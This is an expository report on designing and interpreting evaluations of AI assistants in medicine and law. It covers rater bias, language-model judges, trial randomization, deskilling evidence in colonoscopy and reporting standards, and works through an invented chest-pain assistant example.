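Panels and AI systems can come to share mistakes in several ways. An AI trained on doctors' past reports may learn their habitual errors, and a tumour may be too faint for either to see. The easiest cause to avoid is letting the panel see the AI's output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. An evaluator who used their reports as the reference standard would have seen the share of correct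 AI warnings rise from 70% to 88%, even if the software had not changed. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the evaluator couldn't tell which from the reports.

Mistakes that experts share can also lower an AI's measured accuracy. The Mount Sinai specialists had the patient's history, which the AI did not, and much the same training as the radiologists they were judging. If radiologists tend to misread certain images, the specialists would have misread them too and marked the AI wrong for reading them correctly.

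### Better standards and what they cost

Raters should work separately, without seeing the AI's output or knowing which decisions had its help. This takes a lot of expert time, since five specialists each reading 324 cases makes 1,620 readings. Blinding also fails if raters can recognize AI-assisted work by its style, and it doesn't prevent mistakes that come from shared training.

More raters help if their mistakes are independent. When each is wrong in 15% of cases, a majority of three is wrong in about 6% and a majority of five in about 3%. A true 6-point gain would then appear as 4.2 points with one rater, 5.3 with three and 5.7 with five. If all the raters miss the same tumour because the image doesn't show it, a panel of 50 is no better than one rater. Evaluators should also report how often the raters disagreed and whether the result holds in the cases where they agreed. Dropping the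 disputed cases would make the standard more reliable, but it may remove the cases in which doctors most need help.

Raters can seem to disagree even when they hold the same opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one on most rating forms. Two such raters may pick different answers, or everyone may pick the cautious option and create a false consensus. The researchers propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their test, five commercial language models rated text for toxicity. Researchers usually choose among models by agreement with a single "correct" rating, but the model chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen when several answers could count. However, a rater who may give several answers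 can avoid a hard judgement by accepting everything, and a very permissive score doesn't separate good work from adequate work.

Later outcomes, such as the interval cancers in the Swedish trial, don't depend on a rater's opinion. But they take time to appear, treatment can change them, and the decision itself may prevent anyone from observing them, as it does when a judge denies bail. Giving extra tests to a random sample of patients solves the last problem, because chance, rather than the doctor's suspicion, determines who is tested. When a condition is rare, though, the sample must be large. If tests on 500 patients whom doctors had cleared find 10 with the condition, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. Patients also have to consent, and a risky test such as a biopsy is hard to justify for someone who seems well.

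An evaluator can also plant cases with known answers. Testing the panel on them, as well as the doctors, gives an estimate of the error rate *e*. But cases with certain answers tend to be clear-cut, and a professional who spots a planted case may take more care over it. A modest number of planted cases also leaves much uncertainty. Someone who gets 36 of 40 right has an estimated success rate of 90%, with an interval from about 76% to 97%. In live work, a planted case takes time from real patients, and the evaluator must make sure that nobody acts on it.

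### Language models as raters

A language model can grade thousands of reports cheaply, but a panel of models may not be a good substitute for a panel of experts, because models often overlook the same faults. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check whether labels were valid. The models unanimously recognized 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote among them could have caught those errors.

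The difficulty remains with newer models. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of models checked a benchmark of paired sentences and flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. The best model did about as well as one human judge but not as well as three. These were short language tasks, so the figures don't carry over to medical records. The Kenyan study gives a more relevant reason for caution, since AI graders there found a larger benefit from AI than physicians did.

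*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people check a sample of the model's verdicts. The sample shows what share of good work the model passes (*q*₁) and what share of bad work it rejects (*q*₀). If the model passes a share *p* of all the work, the true share of good work is

(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

Suppose the model passes 74% of reports, and in the sample it passes 90% of good ones and 40% of bad ones. The true share of good reports is then (0.74 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 68%.

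A sample from one group may not be enough. Suppose AI-assisted reports are also 68% good, but the bad ones are so well written that the model rejects only 40% of them. It will then pass 80.4% of the assisted reports. If the evaluator applies the 60% rejection rate to both groups, the formula gives 81% for the assisted reports, a false gain of 13 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one correction between groups without a specific justification. The same bias will remain if human checkers don't notice the well-written errors.

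### Law students with AI

Legal writing seldom has a single right answer, so studies of it depend heavily on graders. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found in a blind-graded trial that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason before answering, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources.

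The participants were 127 upper-level law students, although the study's claims, quoted in LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), are about "human lawyers' work". Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with neither. Quality rose in four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. It did not rise for a non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the study.

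In AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the overall score was the average. A memo that gained a point on each of the last three would score 0.6 higher even if its legal content were unchanged. Most of the gains were in those three, although o1-preview also improved the analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Students using o1-preview submitted work with 11 invented facts or sources, compared with 3 for those using Vincent AI. Clear writing matters to a client, but the study gives better evidence that AI improved the writing than that it improved the legal advice.

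The registry entry dates from 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the experiment ended, so it offers less protection than an advance registration against choosing measures after seeing results. Students also timed themselves. The study reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, defining productivity as quality divided by minutes. A few very fast students can make the average of such ratios much larger than the typical time saving.

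In a later trial with about 100 law students, everyone used AI to revise a memo. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. AI may well have that effect, but imperfect grading would produce the same pattern by itself. Some drafts get high marks partly through luck with the grader, so their next marks tend to be lower. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that revised without AI.

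### Physicians on written cases

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial of 92 physicians that found a 6.5-point gain on questions about managing patients. The same difficulty arose there, because these questions can have several reasonable answers. A doctor who finds a lump in a patient's lung might reasonably order a biopsy now, arrange one later or keep watching, depending on the patient. For each of five cases based on real patients, five experts agreed on a scoring guide that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Two graders then marked each response without knowing which ones came from physicians with AI.

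Physicians with GPT-4 scored an average of 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it. Adjusting for differences between physicians and cases reduces this 7.3-point gap to 6.5 points. Few people would list everything in such a broad scoring guide, so these percentages should not be read as pass marks.

The scoring did not penalize wrong answers. A physician who proposed four sensible steps and four useless ones could score as well as one who proposed only the sensible four, but in a hospital the extra steps would cost money and might hurt the patient. Longer answers tended to score higher, and after the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more good ideas. A single blinded reviewer rated the risk of harm and found little difference between the groups. Some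 of the benefit therefore seems real, but its size depends on how heavily the scoring weights thoroughness.

### When the AI does better alone

In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a much larger gap in the earlier trial of diagnostic cases, where the median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians who could use it. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

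The X-ray experiment is more informative because it measured how radiologists used the advice. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it agreed with the panel more closely than radiologists did, even when they had its help. When it was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each case for cloudy areas in the lungs. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false positive is half as bad as a false negative. Their calculation assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Even when they treated a missed diagnosis as extremely harmful, it assigned only 51% of cases to a radiologist, usually without AI.

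This evidence alone isn't enough to justify a hospital adopting that division. The analysis treats each condition separately, although one X-ray may show several, and it assumes the panel is right. It also assumes radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI. The fall in rejected AI findings at the hospitals in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study suggests that habits do change, though accepting more advice is only an improvement if the advice is right.

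A comparison on written cases also favours the AI, because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them into words, which is much of a doctor's job. In the management trial, the researchers also developed the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians had only basic instruction. Legal exercises can have the same bias. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), professors preferred AI answers to students' questions over their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. That result is impressive, but the exercise didn't include finding out what a client had left out.

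### What graded exercises can't show about live decisions

A physician in a one-hour study session has no patients waiting and no reason to fear a complaint. Nobody will carry out the treatment plan, so no patient can refuse it, return with new symptoms or be harmed. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* therefore treats such studies as indirect evidence about surgery. Meeting the patient can also change how a physician judges a plan, which may be why the on-site physicians and the academic reviewers disagreed in Nigeria.

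Short exercises also don't measure how people's use of an assistant changes over time. In the hospitals Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, and acceptance grew over two years. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patients' death rate did not change, which is somewhat reassuring about safety but can't show that diagnoses became more accurate.

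## Designing an evaluation of an assistant already in use

Organizations often don't ask whether an assistant works until their staff are already using it. A good trial is still possible then, even though some people rely on the assistant, others ignore it, and the supplier may be about to replace the model. This section uses an invented example with invented figures. Twelve hospitals use an AI assistant that reads the record of each emergency patient with chest pain and advises the doctor whether to admit the patient or send them home, but the doctor makes the decision.

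### The decision and the cost of each error

The baseline outcome is what would happen to the patient if the doctor sent them home. A false negative, or missed event, is a patient the doctor sends home who then has a heart attack or dies of heart disease within 30 days. A false positive is a patient the doctor admits who would have been fine at home. That patient takes up a bed and may go through risky tests they don't need.

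Without the assistant, doctors send home 7,000 of every 10,000 patients, and 200 of those 7,000 have an event. The missed-event rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2.0%. Evaluators should divide by all patients because the assistant can change how many are sent home. If doctors with the assistant sent home 8,000 and still missed 200 events, the rate among patients sent home would fall from 2.9% to 2.5%, even though just as many people had come to harm.

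The hospitals also need to set *c*, the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, before they collect any data. Suppose a panel of doctors and patients decides that 20 unnecessary admissions are as bad as one missed event, so *c* is 0.05. If the assistant prevents 40 missed events per 10,000 patients, it can cause up to 800 extra unnecessary admissions before it does more harm than good.

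The panel can check its answer against current practice. Admitting everyone would eliminate the 200 false negatives and add 6,800 false positives, which would be an improvement if *c* were below 200 ÷ 6,800, or about 0.03. Choosing 0.01 would therefore imply that the hospitals should admit everyone with chest pain, which the panel probably doesn't intend.

### What would the doctors use instead?

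Many emergency departments already have a simpler aid, the HEART score, which gives points for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, a study of six US emergency departments, treats a score below 4 as low risk. If the twelve hospitals used this score before they bought the assistant, they should compare the assistant with the score. A comparison with no aid at all would include benefits that the hospitals could get from the score at almost no cost.

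Doctors in the comparison group may also consult a general chatbot. Banning this would be hard to enforce and would make the comparison less realistic, so the evaluators should ask how often it happens and describe the comparison as usual practice, including chatbot use.

The software should record the assistant's recommendation for every patient but hide it from doctors in the comparison group. This takes little extra work and lets evaluators put bounds on how well the assistant would perform alone, as the researchers did in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their method can also handle a separate AI-alone group or several competing systems. Few hospitals would let software send patients with chest pain home without a doctor's review, so evaluators there will usually have to rely on the bounds.

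### What to randomize

An evaluation can randomly assign the assistant to patients, shifts, doctors or whole hospitals. Larger units usually reduce spillover, but they also reduce precision, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The table shows this for a trial with 36,000 patients, the number the twelve hospitals would enrol in 18 months. It uses the design effect explained for the Kenyan trial and assumes that patients' outcomes have a correlation of 0.005 within every kind of unit.

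| What chance assigns | Patients per unit | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients | How spillover can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | 1 | 1 | 36,000 | A doctor applies advice about one patient to the next |
| **Shift** | 3 | 1.01 | 35,600 | The same doctor works both kinds of shift |
| **Doctor** | 150 | 1.75 | 20,600 | Colleagues share tips and hand over patients |
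| **Hospital** | 3,000 | 16 | 2,250 | A few doctors work at two hospitals |

Detecting a fall in missed events from 2.0% to 1.6% would take about 34,700 independent patients, according to the sample-size formula used for that trial. Randomizing patients or shifts would provide enough information. Randomizing 240 doctors would require about 125,000 patients, which would take the hospitals more than five years. Randomizing 12 hospitals would never provide enough, because however many patients were included, they would give no more information than 12 ÷ 0.005 = 2,400 independent patients.

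Spillover has a price too. If patients in the comparison group get a share *s* of the assistant's benefit through what their doctors have learned, the measured difference shrinks to 1 − *s* of the true one, and the necessary sample grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)².

For a trial of this size, randomizing doctors therefore gives a better chance of detecting the effect only if it prevents spillover that would hide more than about a quarter of the benefit, and randomizing hospitals only if it prevents spillover that would hide more than about three-quarters. A bigger sample doesn't correct the underestimate that spillover causes, so a trial with heavy spillover may show that the assistant helps but still make the benefit look much smaller than it is.

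Randomizing by shift is a reasonable choice for the chest-pain trial. It loses almost no precision, and doctors don't have to change their habits from one patient to the next. The evaluators should draw the schedule at random within each hospital, because staff could predict which shifts have the assistant if the shifts alternated. To check for spillover, the evaluators could give some doctors the assistant on a quarter of their shifts and others on three-quarters, again at random. If the doctors who have it more often also do better than the others on shifts without it, they are probably carrying over what they have learned.

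The choice of unit also affects who takes part. Some programmers refuse to work without AI. METR points out that randomizing programmers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But it would deter even more of them from taking part, since half would have to do every task without AI, and it would make the estimate less precise.

### One outcome and the steps that lead to it

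The chest-pain trial needs one primary outcome, and missed events within 30 days is the obvious choice. If the evaluators test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level and the assistant affects none of them, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 40%. The evaluators should report unnecessary admissions alongside the primary outcome because they need both measures to apply the panel's weights.

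A short chain of process measures can then help explain the result:

1. On what share of patients did the doctor open the advice?
2. How often did the final decision differ from the plan the doctor would otherwise have followed, judging by the comparison group?
3. Did the extra admissions include people who turned out to need treatment?
4. Did fewer patients have a missed event?

If missed events don't fall, finding the first step that failed can help show what to fix. For example, doctors not opening the assistant is a different problem from the assistant persuading them to admit the wrong people.

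The RAPIDxAI trial shows why process measures can't replace outcomes. It randomly assigned 12 emergency departments in South Australia to use an AI tool or standard care for suspected heart attacks, and included 3,029 patients with raised troponin. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) reports that more patients classified as having a type 1 heart attack, the kind that starts with a diseased artery, received statins with the tool (81.8% compared with 68.0%). Among the other patients, fewer had an invasive examination of their arteries with the tool (5.2% compared with 9.4%). But within six months, 26.0% of patients in the AI group and 26.4% in the standard-care group had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a cardiovascular problem (hazard ratio 0.99,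 confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14).

The process results may also be unreliable because they compare patients who received the same classification, and the tool gave doctors the probability of each type of heart attack. If the tool changed which patients were classified as type 1, the two sets of type 1 patients were no longer comparable. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating each process measure for everyone in the group, even if that makes the percentages less striking.

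### Finding the events that nobody sees

After one hospital sends a patient home, the patient may have a heart attack and go to another hospital, or die at home. The evaluators therefore need regional hospital records and the death register, and should telephone a random sample of patients to see what the records miss. They must search equally hard for heart attacks in both groups, because if doctors with the assistant arranged more follow-up visits, those visits would uncover more mild heart attacks and make the assistant look worse.

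Some events, such as a small rise in troponin in someone with kidney disease, will be open to dispute. Specialists should judge these separately and without knowing the patient's group, with the precautions described for chest X-rays.

Nobody can observe whether an admitted patient would have been fine at home, but because the trial is randomized, evaluators can still use the method from Dane County to calculate the change in unnecessary admissions.

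That method requires the assistant to affect patients only through the decision to admit or discharge. A doctor could break this requirement by telling a patient "the computer agrees that your heart is fine", because the patient may then wait longer before coming back with new pain. The evaluators could ask doctors not to mention the assistant's advice, and ask a sample of patients whether their doctor mentioned it.

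### Registering the plan and counting everyone

Before the first patient enters the trial, the evaluators should put the plan in a public registry that dates each entry. The plan should fix the primary outcome, the value of *c*, the sample size, the subgroups, the version of the model and what happens if the software fails. An article about the design is useful, but readers have to look at the registry to know whether the plan came first. For example, *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of RAPIDxAI, but it appeared in a 2025 journal volume, after the results had been presented at a conference in September 2024.

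The intention-to-treat analysis counts each patient under the shift in which they arrived, even if the doctor ignored the assistant, the system was down, or a doctor on the next shift made the decision. The same rule applies if someone in the comparison group saw the advice by mistake. Agweyu and colleagues report that this happened in Kenya, where a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult.

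The result is the effect of making the assistant available in ordinary practice, where doctors sometimes don't use it and it sometimes breaks down. Hospitals need this figure when deciding whether to renew a contract. To find out how much the assistant helps when doctors use it, they need a further calculation.

### When nobody will give up access

If the doctors refuse to work any shift without the assistant, or the contract forbids switching it off, the evaluators can instead randomize which doctors are encouraged to use it. Everyone keeps access, but half the doctors also get a short demonstration and a reminder on their screens.

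Encouraged doctors use the assistant for 70% of their patients and the others for 20%. Missed events are 1.8% in the first group and 2.0% in the second. If encouragement never puts anyone off, there are three kinds of patient:

| The doctor uses the assistant | Share of patients | Change in missed events due to encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| With or without encouragement | 20% | None |
| Only with encouragement | 50% | *E* |
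| In neither case | 30% | None |

The whole difference of −0.2 points must come from the middle row. Since 0.5 × *E* = −0.2,

*E* = (1.8 − 2.0) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = −0.4 percentage points.

The assistant prevents an estimated four missed events per 1,000 patients among those whose doctors used it because of the encouragement. This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Chance decided who received encouragement, and encouragement really did raise use.
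- Encouragement affected patients only by getting doctors to use the assistant. If the demonstration also reminded doctors of the warning signs of a heart attack, and this alone prevented 0.1 points of missed events, the assistant's effect would be only −0.2.
- No doctor used the assistant less because of the encouragement. An irritating reminder could have that effect on some people.
- Encouraged doctors didn't change how their colleagues treated patients.

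The data can confirm that use went up, but they can't prove the second and third assumptions. The demonstration should therefore cover only how to operate the assistant, and the other doctors could attend an equally long session on something unrelated to the heart.

The estimate doesn't apply to the enthusiasts who would have used the assistant anyway or to the doctors who never used it. Enthusiasts may benefit more, because they have learned when to trust it, or less, because they have stopped checking it. The hospitals would need other evidence before requiring all doctors to use it.

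Encouragement also requires many patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 73,000 patients per group, compared with 17,300 for a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. Allowing for patients who share a doctor would raise both numbers. With 18,000 patients in each group, the estimate of −0.4 percentage points would have an interval from about −1.0 to +0.2. An evaluator should first test the encouragement on a few doctors, because halving the difference in use between the groups would quadruple the necessary sample.

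### Staggered roll-out

If more hospitals are waiting for the assistant, the group that runs them can choose at random the order in which they get it. Every hospital eventually receives it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

The next table shows four groups of hospitals that adopt the assistant three months apart. In this example the assistant has no effect on missed events, which are falling everywhere for other reasons.

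| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| **Group B** | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| **Group C** | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| **Group D** | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |
| **Missed events in every group** | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

If each group has the same number of patients, missed events average 2.1% without the assistant and 1.9% with it. This difference of 0.2 percentage points arises only because the periods with the assistant came later, on average, but an analysis that ignored calendar time would report it as a benefit. Comparing hospitals within the same three months removes the error. The analysis of such a trial must therefore allow for calendar time, and also for hospitals that need several months to learn how to use the assistant well.

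Emergency medicine has recently used this design. In the PRESC1SE-MI trial, which did not involve AI, 20 hospitals in 11 countries switched from repeating the troponin test three hours after the first test to repeating it after one hour. AlphaGalileo's *Rapid testing for heart attacks does not reduce length of emergency department* (2026) reports that, across 67,624 visits, the median stay in the emergency department was 309 minutes with either schedule. The rate of death or new heart attack within 30 days was also similar, at 1.1% with the faster schedule and 1.2% with the slower one. Patients may still have had to wait for specialist reviews or free beds, and an accurate assistant could fail to shorten stays for the same reason. *The Limit of Detection in the Emergency Department Trial (LEGEND)* (Greenslade, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) used a staggered roll-out to evaluate another strategy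 for ruling out heart attacks quickly.

The design is of little use once every hospital has the assistant, unless the supplier releases a major new version that hospitals can receive in random order. Most organizations also have few units to randomize, so the design has the same low precision as randomizing whole hospitals, although comparing each hospital with its own earlier results recovers some of the lost precision.

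### Keeping a few cases without the aid

A trial measures the assistant's effect in one period. That effect can change afterwards as the mix of patients shifts, doctors get used to the tool, and the supplier alters it. The twelve hospitals could keep measuring the effect indefinitely by having the software hide the advice for a random 5% of patients.

This permanent comparison group would contain 1,200 of the 24,000 patients who come each year. About 24 of them would have a missed event, far too few to show whether the assistant still lowers the rate of missed events by 0.4 percentage points. The estimate would be uncertain by about 0.8 points in either direction after one year and by a little under 0.4 after five. Changes in doctors' decisions would be detectable sooner. If doctors normally admit 30% of patients, one year's data would give the assistant's effect on admissions to within about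 2.6 points. A sudden change in that effect after a software update would be a reason to investigate.

The group also provides decisions made without the assistant's influence, which are useful for retraining or replacing the model later. But doctors who work without the advice for only one patient in 20 may handle that patient worse than they would have before the assistant was introduced. If they do, the comparison will show what would happen if the hospitals suddenly lost the assistant, which may differ from what would have happened if they had never bought it.

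### Updates that date a trial before it appears

The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the article in June 2026. The trial's model, GPT-4o, was out of date by then, so Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark". The article names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled on 22 April, so the model may have changed during the trial.

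The chest-pain evaluators could ask the supplier to freeze the model for 18 months, which would make the result easy to interpret but might deprive patients of improvements. Or they could evaluate the assistant with its updates included. In that case, the software must record which version was used for each patient, and the result is an average over all the versions.

Evaluators can assess a new version without starting again by running it on 10,000 past cases and counting how often its recommendation differs from the old version's. If 300 recommendations differ, the update can change at most about 3% of decisions, provided that doctors respond only to the recommendation and not to its wording. Specialists can then review those 300 cases. If many of the changes look important, the hospitals can randomly assign the old and new versions to different shifts. No doctor has to work without an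 assistant in such a trial, but the trial can't show whether either version is better than none.

An old trial is therefore still partly useful, because it shows whether doctors act on good advice and whether acting on it helps patients. A more accurate model may not change either by much. If the trial found that doctors ignored sound warnings, a better model alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

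### Do doctors lose their unaided skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot these growths. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

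| | Examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the doctors really had become worse at detection without AI, this matters for every trial that uses the same doctors as its comparison group. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in the examinations with AI off, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors had achieved earlier. Chance could explain either difference, but they show how much the estimated effect of AI can depend on the comparison.

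Other things besides AI use changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

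Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the article doesn't make clear how patients came to be examined without AI in the second period, or report how long the doctors spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later patients included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the later patients were also about three years younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and for being over 60 hardly changed the result, though this can't account for unrecorded differences. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in both periods.

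A Norwegian study did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
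| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the period after AI with the period before was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a fall of up to about five points is possible. For the less experienced doctors, AI helped while it was on, and the adjusted comparison showed no lasting learning or harm, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. This study also lacked a group that never had AI, so a general improvement over time could have hidden a loss.

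*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that in Japan, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI over three years, while weaker ones stayed the same. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that invasive cancers were more than twice as common among the findings without AI. The letter's full title states that AI reduces the detection of such cancers, but this is too strong because patients were not randomly assigned to AI. The letter's broader warning is sound because, if the extra growths found with AI are mostly tiny, the detection rate can rise without more cancers being prevented, which would make it a poor process measure.

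Loss of unaided skill is therefore plausible but not established. How much it would matter depends partly on how often doctors have to work without the aid. Suppose the chest-pain assistant lowers the rate of missed events by 0.4 points from the doctors' original rate, but whenever it is down, the rate is 1 point higher than it was originally. If it is down 2% of the time, the average benefit is still 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 1, or about 0.37 points. The loss would matter more if doctors also became worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes, because that would reduce the benefit while the assistant was running.

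van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. To find out whether the assistant causes a decline, the twelve hospitals would also need doctors who have never used it. They could give both groups the same set of written cases every year, without the assistant. A hospital still waiting for a staggered roll-out would be a good place to find the comparison group.

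### Too slow, too costly or unethical?

People who think an assistant is useful often object to a trial, and their concern about delay is the easiest to answer because enrollment can be quick. The Kenyan researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and nearly all of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication. Hospitals evaluating their own assistant can act on the results as soon as the planned analysis is complete. Trials that measure rare outcomes take longer, and the chest-pain trial took 18 months, but the assistant will probably be in use for all of that time anyway, and the hospitals would learn much less from that use without randomization.

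The cost of a trial depends mostly on how much new data it needs. When the software does the randomizing and existing records supply the outcomes, the main expenses are analysis, follow-up calls and specialist judgements of disputed cases. If the assistant costs $20 per patient, the twelve hospitals pay $480,000 a year. If a $500,000 trial led them to drop a useless product, it would pay for itself in just over a year.

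A local evaluation can change a decision about whether to keep using an assistant, even when other places have reported good results. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. In a three-month trial of one device at her unit at Stanford, doctors found them in 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without. The unit did not continue with the device, choosing not to pay for something unproven. The trial did not show that the device was useless, because the interval around the difference still included a worthwhile benefit.

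The most serious objection is that it seems unethical to withhold an assistant from half the patients when their doctors believe it saves lives. But practitioners' impressions and accuracy on old records are weak evidence of benefit. RAPIDxAI found no improvement in patients' outcomes, and deaths rose at two hospitals with the kidney alert, for reasons nobody could establish. Giving everyone an untested assistant also exposes them to an unknown risk, and does not show whether the assistant helps.

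Once good trials have shown that an aid prevents deaths in similar patients, evaluators need a strong reason to withhold it. Instead of withholding it, they should compare versions of the aid or ways of presenting its advice. The choice is harder when the evidence is promising but uncertain. Treating 5% of patients without the assistant, as a permanent comparison group, means fewer patients miss a possible benefit than with an even split, but it takes much longer to get an answer. If the assistant does help, that delay may also slow its adoption elsewhere.

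Whether a trial needs patients' consent depends on the risk and on local rules. The Polish centres didn't need it for the trial of AI in screening, because the device was already approved and minimally invasive and the trial aimed to improve an existing health service. In Kenya, both patients and clinicians gave written consent. Someone with severe chest pain would struggle to read a consent form, but excluding everyone too ill to consent would leave out the patients with the most at stake. An ethics committee might accept public notices and a right to opt out instead of individual consent, since a doctor still sees every patient and makes the decision.

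To also protect patients during the trial, an independent board should review the results at planned intervals, by hospital as well as overall, because the pattern in the kidney trial did not show in the combined figures. The Kenyan board held its first review after 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The chest-pain board should also be able to stop the trial if the assistant proves clearly beneficial. The rule for doing so should be set in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result would produce many false successes.

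### Reporting what happened

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), from the European clinical research network ECRIN, explains that the 2025 edition, which replaces the 2010 one, has 30 items and a diagram showing what happened to the participants. Seven items are new, including ones on data sharing, conflicts of interest, and which sites and professionals could take part. The last is especially useful for decision aids, because an assistant tested only on volunteers may do worse with everyone else.

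*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT with items for trials of artificial intelligence. Researchers should describe the AI system, the skills its users need, how they handled its inputs and outputs, how people worked with it, and what errors it made. Anyone reporting a trial now should combine these items with the 2025 CONSORT checklist. Agweyu and colleagues (2026) still used CONSORT-AI with an extension of the 2010 edition for trials that randomize groups.

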